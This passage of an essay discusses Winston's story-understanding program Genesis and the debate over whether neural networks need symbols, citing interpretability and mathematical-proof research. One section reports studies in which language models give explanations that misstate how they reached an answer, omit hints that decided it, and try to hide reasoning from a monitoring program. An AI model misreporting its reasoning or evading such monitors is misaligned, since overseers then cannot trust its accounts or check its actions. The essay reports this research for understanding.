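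Genesis could also slant a story. When its builders told it to make the woodcutter in *Hansel and Gretel* likable, it emphasized his good deeds, deleted his bad ones and drew attention to the witch's bad deeds. Winston remarked that he was carefully avoiding the word "propaganda". A machine that can explain things and model its listener has much of what it needs to mislead that listener, so the ability to explain does not by itself make a machine safe.

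### Whether language models explain themselves truthfully

A large language model can talk at length about how such models work, which Watson could not do, and it will give reasons for any answer it has produced. Unlike Genesis, it does not normally produce those reasons from a record of its own steps. It generates them in the same way as the rest of its text, so they may be fluent but wrong.

Anthropic researchers found a clear case of this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025), which traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of internal features estimated the sum, while another computed its last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. It had presumably learned that explanation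 from people's writing, separately from learning to add.

One might expect reasoning models, which write out their steps before answering, to do better. Winston thought that talking to themselves helps people think. He cited a study of eight physics students in which the four best made about three and a half times as many remarks to themselves as the four worst, though he noted that the study did not show that the talking made them better.

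Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), also at Anthropic, tested such models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39%, so the written reasoning usually left out something that had decided the answer.

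Written reasoning is more informative when the model cannot reach the answer without it. In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) gave models tasks hard enough to require written steps. The models struggled to hide what they were doing from a program that read those steps. In such cases the text is closer to Genesis's record, since later steps depend on earlier ones.

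Models may also have a little direct access to their own workings. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) inserted the internal pattern for a concept into a running model and asked whether it noticed anything. Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept only about 20% of the time, so any such access is unreliable.

### People misreport their reasons too

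People can also be wrong about the reasons for their own choices. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but shoppers picked the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None of them gave its position as a reason, and nearly all denied it when the experimenter suggested it.

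In an interview with Wired in December 2018, the month of Winston and Holmes's report, Geoffrey Hinton said that people cannot explain how they do most things, and that asking them to explain a decision forces them to "make up a story". He therefore thought that regulators should judge AI systems by how well they perform, and that requiring the systems to explain themselves would be a disaster. Hinton was describing stories that people invent after a decision, whereas Winston thought people used stories to do the thinking itself.

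The objection defeats one version of Winston's demand. If a machine had to account for everything that went into a decision, no person would pass, and neither would Genesis, whose search is unexplained. The objection is less successful against the comparison with a court. Courts cross-examine witnesses and look for other evidence because witnesses misremember and invent things. Machines' explanations are easier to check than people's. Chen and colleagues could ask a model the same question with and without the hint, and Lindsey and colleagues could look inside the model while it did the sum. Researchers cannot erase a shopper's memory of the first choice and repeat the experiment with the stockings in a different order.

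Hinton's alternative, judging a system by its performance, works well when the tests resemble the conditions in which people will use it. But it can fail, as it did with the school-bus photographs, where a network that did well on ordinary pictures gave the wrong answer to one that looked no different. Its test score did not reveal this weakness. Knowing which features of the picture the network relied on might have revealed it, but someone would still have to check the network's own explanation against what it actually does.

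## Whether a neural network needs symbols: Winston, Gary Marcus and their opponents

Near the end of their 2018 report, Winston and Holmes gave two reasons to doubt that ever larger networks were the best way to approach stories.

David Marr, who studied vision at MIT in the 1970s, criticized researchers for trying whatever mechanism was popular on every problem. He wanted them to work out what a task requires before choosing a mechanism for it. A person designing a cash register, for example, should know the rules of addition before deciding between gears and transistors. Winston and Holmes thought that starting with a deep network reverses this order.

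The other was the abstraction barrier, a standard idea in software engineering. Once one level of a system works, people can build on it without looking inside. A programmer who sorts a list of names does not need to know how the chip stores a letter. Winston and Holmes treated neurons as the lower level and story understanding as the higher one. They said the neurons have to supply ways to build deeply nested symbolic descriptions, make quick inferences, and search for concepts such as revenge.

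Neither reason shows that scale will fail. Marr's rule is good advice for people who want to understand a task, but evolution produced human brains without analysing anything first. The abstraction barrier lets engineers think about one level at a time, but this does not mean that somebody has to design each level separately, because training might produce both together.

Winston's position also contains two separate claims. The first is that scaling up networks and their training data is the wrong route to human-like story understanding. The second is that a network with human-like intelligence must contain the equivalent of a symbolic layer, however it was built. If someone trained an enormous network on an enormous amount of text without considering symbols, and later found that it was using symbols internally, that would count against the first claim and support the second. Winston and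 Holmes allowed for such a result, since they asked brain scientists to find out how symbolic descriptions can emerge from neural circuitry.

### Gary Marcus and the hybrid view

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who taught at New York University, is the best-known critic of deep learning who argues for using symbols. In *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018), he listed ten problems, among them that deep networks need too much data, transfer poorly to new situations and have no natural way to represent nested structure. A person told that a "schmister" is a sister over the age of 10 but under 21 knows at once whether they have one. The networks of the time could not learn a word from its definition and needed many examples. Marcus wanted engineers to keep deep learning as one tool among several and combine it with symbolic programs.

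His article *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), written for Nautilus, opens with Hinton's advice in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists. Much of the article is about scale. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI had found that a language model's prediction error L falls smoothly as its number of parameters N grows, roughly as

L(N) = (N₀/N)^0.076

where N₀ is a constant. Ten times as many parameters therefore reduce the error by about 16%, if the training data keeps pace. Marcus objected that this measures how well a model predicts text and not how well it comprehends anything. He repeated the argument in Fortune (2025), where he wrote that he always knew the trend could not last.

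Since then, Marcus has argued that AI companies are quietly taking his advice. In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (2025), he presented the newest models as evidence for neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with symbolic programs. He argues that neural networks learn well but generalize weakly, while symbolic systems generalize well but learn weakly. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus (2026) argue that combining the two is the most promising path to robust reasoning. In May 2026, Marcus wrote on X that neurosymbolic AI "is saving deep learning from hitting the wall".

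This makes his prediction hard to test, because he can attribute a model's failure to the limits of deep learning and the success of a model with symbolic tools to those tools. A fair test would compare the same model with and without its tools.

Marcus and Winston want symbols for different reasons. Marcus starts from the mistakes that networks make and looks for a system people can rely on. In an interview with Communications of the ACM, he compared language models to fast, automatic thinking and classical AI to slow deliberation, and he suggested combining them as the human mind does. Winston started from the difference between people and other primates, and he built Genesis as a model of it. A hybrid that never made a mistake in a contract would go a long way towards satisfying Marcus, but it might not help explain the difference that interested Winston. Genesis, which could not read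 an ordinary story, would be a poor product by Marcus's standards. Marcus can also accept a symbolic program that runs alongside the network, whereas for Winston the thinking itself has to be symbolic.

Chomsky was closer to Winston on this point. At the 2011 MIT symposium where Winston talked about Watson, Chomsky complained that statistical work on language counts approximating unanalysed data as a success. Boris Katz, who developed the parser that Genesis uses, told MIT Technology Review in 2019 that voice assistants made him proud but almost embarrassed, because they were so stupid. He looked to the study of human intelligence for better ideas.

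### Sutton and Hinton

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by reward), published the best-known argument for scale, *The Bitter Lesson*, in March 2019, three months after Winston and Holmes's report. He wrote that researchers repeatedly build their own knowledge into programs, which helps at first, but that progress then stalls and general methods that can use more computing power overtake these programs. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In chess, a program that searched enormous numbers of positions did better than methods based on how people understand the game.

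Genesis, with its handwritten rules, fits this description well. But Sutton's lesson is about what works best, while Winston wanted to know how people think. The lesson is also compatible with using symbols. Sutton recommended two methods, learning and search, and the program that beat the world chess champion in 1997 searched through explicit, symbolic descriptions of the board.

Hinton objected more directly. In November 2020, he told MIT Technology Review that deep learning would be able "to do everything", but only after quite a few conceptual breakthroughs, especially about how a network can reason, and a massive increase in scale. In the same interview he rejected the idea of symbols in the head. People write and read symbols, he said, and wrongly conclude that the brain manipulates symbols in between. He thought the brain contained only large vectors of neural activity, that is, long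 lists of numbers.

If Hinton was right, Winston's inner language does not exist. But lists of numbers can also encode symbols, as they do in every computer, so to settle the dispute researchers have to find out what a network's vectors do, not just that it has them.

### Looking for symbols inside language models

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked inside Llama 3 70B, an open model with 70 billion parameters. They gave it two complete groups of three words and one unfinished group, such as "cup moss cup, rail pen rail, fork lamp". The right continuation is "fork", because these groups follow the pattern ABA. Other problems used the pattern ABB. The researchers chose the words at random, so the model could not rely on which words usually go together. The model answered correctly 95% of the time.

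Marcus had used such patterns to argue for symbols in the mind. In 1999, he and his colleagues played seven-month-old infants two minutes of syllables such as "ga ti ga". The infants then listened longer to new syllables that broke the pattern, which suggests they had learned a rule about positions and not just particular sounds.

Yang and colleagues found that Llama solves the problem with three kinds of attention heads, which are parts of the network that pick out earlier words and bring information from them to the current position:

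1. In the early layers, symbol abstraction heads compare the words in a group and give each one a role, A or B.
2. In the middle layers, symbolic induction heads look at the roles in the complete groups and predict which role comes next.
3. In the later layers, retrieval heads find the word that has this role in the unfinished group.

In the example, the middle layers predict "A", and the later layers look up what A stands for and find "fork". Programmers do the same thing when they use a variable to retrieve a stored value.

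To check this account, the researchers copied the heads' activity between pairs of problems in which the same word played A in one and B in the other. If a head carried only the word, the copy should have made no difference, but the model's output shifted towards the other pattern. As they switched off the heads they had identified, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. They had to switch off nearly all the other heads in the same layers to have the same effect.

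However, the first two kinds of heads also kept some information about the particular words, so the roles were not completely abstract. This matters for Winston because his symbolic layer is not supposed to depend on how the level below works, and Llama's partly does. People's reasoning isn't fully abstract either, since they judge the same logical argument differently when its subject changes. A completely independent layer may therefore be the wrong thing to look for in either case.

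McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, looked for symbols in a different way. If a network simply added up its vectors for "cats", "chase" and "dogs", then "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would get the same total. One solution is to combine each word, or filler, with its role in the sentence before adding:

W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

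Here fᵢ is the vector for a word and rᵢ is the vector for its role, such as subject or object. ⊗ multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other, W stretches the result, and b shifts it. The sum represents "cats" as subject differently from "cats" as object.

McCoy and colleagues fitted this formula to the internal vectors of seven language models. When they replaced the models' own vectors with the formula's output, the models behaved much as before. When they edited the vector for "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" to move "clever" from the doctor to the lawyer, the model behaved as though it had read about a clever lawyer. These large vectors carry symbolic structure, a combination that Hinton's contrast leaves out.

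### Learned symbols and the two claims

These results support Winston's claim about symbols but count against his claim about scale. Nobody designed Llama's symbol abstraction heads. They came from training a network with billions of parameters on a very large body of text, the approach Winston and Holmes resisted. Yang and colleagues similarly think their findings conflict with Marcus's claim that symbol processing must be innate, but can be read as vindicating the claim that human thinking needs symbols of some kind.

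In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) tested whether the designers had built symbols in without noticing, through attention. Attention compares words with each other and keeps the information used to find a word separate from the information retrieved, which resembles a variable and its value. Li and Webb trained small networks from scratch on the ABA and ABB patterns. To measure whether a network used roles, they replaced its internal code for one role with its code for the other and counted how often the answer changed to match. The answer changed every time, even in a plain network without attention, though the ordinary design learned in about half as many steps.

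Whether swapping the roles changed the answer depended on the variety of the training data. With 200 examples, swapping them almost never changed the answer, and with 100,000 it always did. The effect nearly vanished when each word always appeared in the same role during training, so that memorizing the words was enough. Networks trained this way on a small vocabulary did well on ordinary test problems but failed when Li and Webb reversed the words' roles. In this small case, a network without symbols looked competent until the situation changed, a failure Marcus has attributed to deep learning for years.

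The difference in how much data children and networks need also gives Winston and Holmes some support. The infants needed two minutes of syllables, although they had already heard speech for seven months and had brains shaped by evolution. The gap is just as large for language as a whole. In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) estimate that a human learns from 10 million to 100 million words, while a large language model learns from trillions. Language models trained on as many words as a child receives have much less impressive abilities. Training at a larger scale may therefore give a network symbols, but children acquire them from far less data.

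Griffiths and colleagues are less convinced that minds contain symbols. Neural networks can now combine familiar ideas in new ways, produce new sentences and learn from a few examples, all abilities that people had cited as evidence for symbols in the mind. They use Marr's distinction between what a task requires and how a system carries it out. Symbols may describe the task of speaking English or doing logic, while the brain, like a network, only approximates them. Winston used Marr to argue against starting with networks, but Griffiths and colleagues use the same framework to explain how a network could carry out these tasks.

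Winston's claim cannot be refuted if any network that behaves as though it had symbols counts as having "the equivalent of a symbolic layer". The claim needs a test that does not depend on behaviour alone, and Li and Webb's swap is a reasonable candidate. A network that followed rules as flexibly as people do, but had no internal roles that anyone could find and swap, would be strong evidence against Winston.

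So far the evidence covers simple structures. An ABA pattern has variables but no nesting, so it is much simpler than a description of a hawk inside a description of John's belief. The evidence also comes from particular networks, and finding symbols in those does not prove that every capable network needs them. Li and Webb reproduced only part of the mechanism in Llama, because their networks developed symbol abstraction heads but applied the rule by a different method. The researchers are also a fairly small group. Taylor Webb co-wrote both studies of the ABA patterns and the article by Griffiths and colleagues, which McCoy also co-wrote.

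### A theorem and its proof checker

In November 2026, AI models proved VP ≠ VNP, which Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979. The conjecture concerns two formulas for turning a square table of numbers into a single number. For the table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a table with n rows, each formula adds up n! products, which is already 3,628,800 when n is 10. The minus signs in the determinant allow shortcuts, so a computer can calculate it in a number of steps that grows only as a power of n. The theorem shows that the permanent has no such shortcut for any method that uses only addition and multiplication.

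Anthropic released a proof on 23 November and OpenAI released another later the same day. According to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (*I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, 2026), Anthropic's proof shows that the number of operations must grow at least as fast as

exp(c · (log n)^(4/3))

for some positive constant c. Any fixed power nᵏ equals exp(k · log n), and (log n)^(4/3) eventually overtakes k · log n however large k is. OpenAI's version has 5/4 in place of 4/3, which is weaker but still enough.

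Both proofs come with a version in Lean, a symbolic language that lets a computer check every step. Faisal (2026) reports in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* that an Anthropic model found the result, wrote the 70-page paper and produced about 73,000 lines of Lean. A neural network produced the argument and a symbolic program verified it, which looks like the partnership Marcus recommends.

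Marcus had made this case the day before, about a different theorem. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026), he called the result "truly, genuinely amazing". But he stressed that a gifted mathematician had guided the model for months, and that the work depended on Lean and on mathlib, a library of over two million lines of mathematics that people had written for it. He doubted that the success would spread to medicine and business, which have nothing comparable. His point about Lean also applies to VP ≠ VNP, but the one about human guidance has less force there, because Faisal credits the model with the discovery.

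How much the VP ≠ VNP proofs favour the hybrid view depends on when the model used Lean. In October, after OpenAI released a large batch of results, Marcus asked in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* whether the model wrote whole proofs that Lean then checked, or worked back and forth with Lean. Aaronson says that Lean certified the VP ≠ VNP proofs, but does not say whether it helped to find them. If Lean only checked finished proofs, the network came up with the ideas by itself. Symbolic checkers may also have helped during training, since developers use them to teach models to reason.

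*Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence* (2026) argues against the hybrid reading by comparing two systems that attempted the International Mathematical Olympiad. In 2024, Google DeepMind's system searched for proofs in Lean, needed people to translate the problems, and reached the silver-medal standard. A year later, a system that reasoned in ordinary language reached gold. The essay concludes that symbols are tools which people and networks both find useful, and that the intelligence lies in seeing which path to try. The comparison gives this view some support, but a year of general progress separates the two systems, so the improvement may not have come from removing Lean.

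The VP ≠ VNP proof therefore supports Marcus's argument about reliability, because Lean gives mathematicians a reason to accept the result without trusting the model. It gives much less support to the idea that a network needs a symbolic system to find a proof.

A checker outside the network has no bearing on Winston's claim about symbols, just as a mathematician's use of Lean is not evidence about the mathematician's brain. The 73,000 lines of Lean code are more relevant, because Lean code consists of nested symbolic expressions and the model produced enough correct ones to complete a research proof. The model can therefore handle nested structure, though only a study of its internal workings could show whether it does so with symbols.

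The proof also bears on Winston's view that reasoning is a by-product of making stories. If he was right, we would not expect a machine to become a first-rate reasoner while it still loses track of novels, as leading models did in tests published earlier in 2026. The model that found the proof may follow novels better than those models did. Winston could also have answered that a proof is a story, because each step leads to the next and serves a purpose. His definition of a story is broad enough to allow that, but then success at mathematics could never count against his hypothesis.
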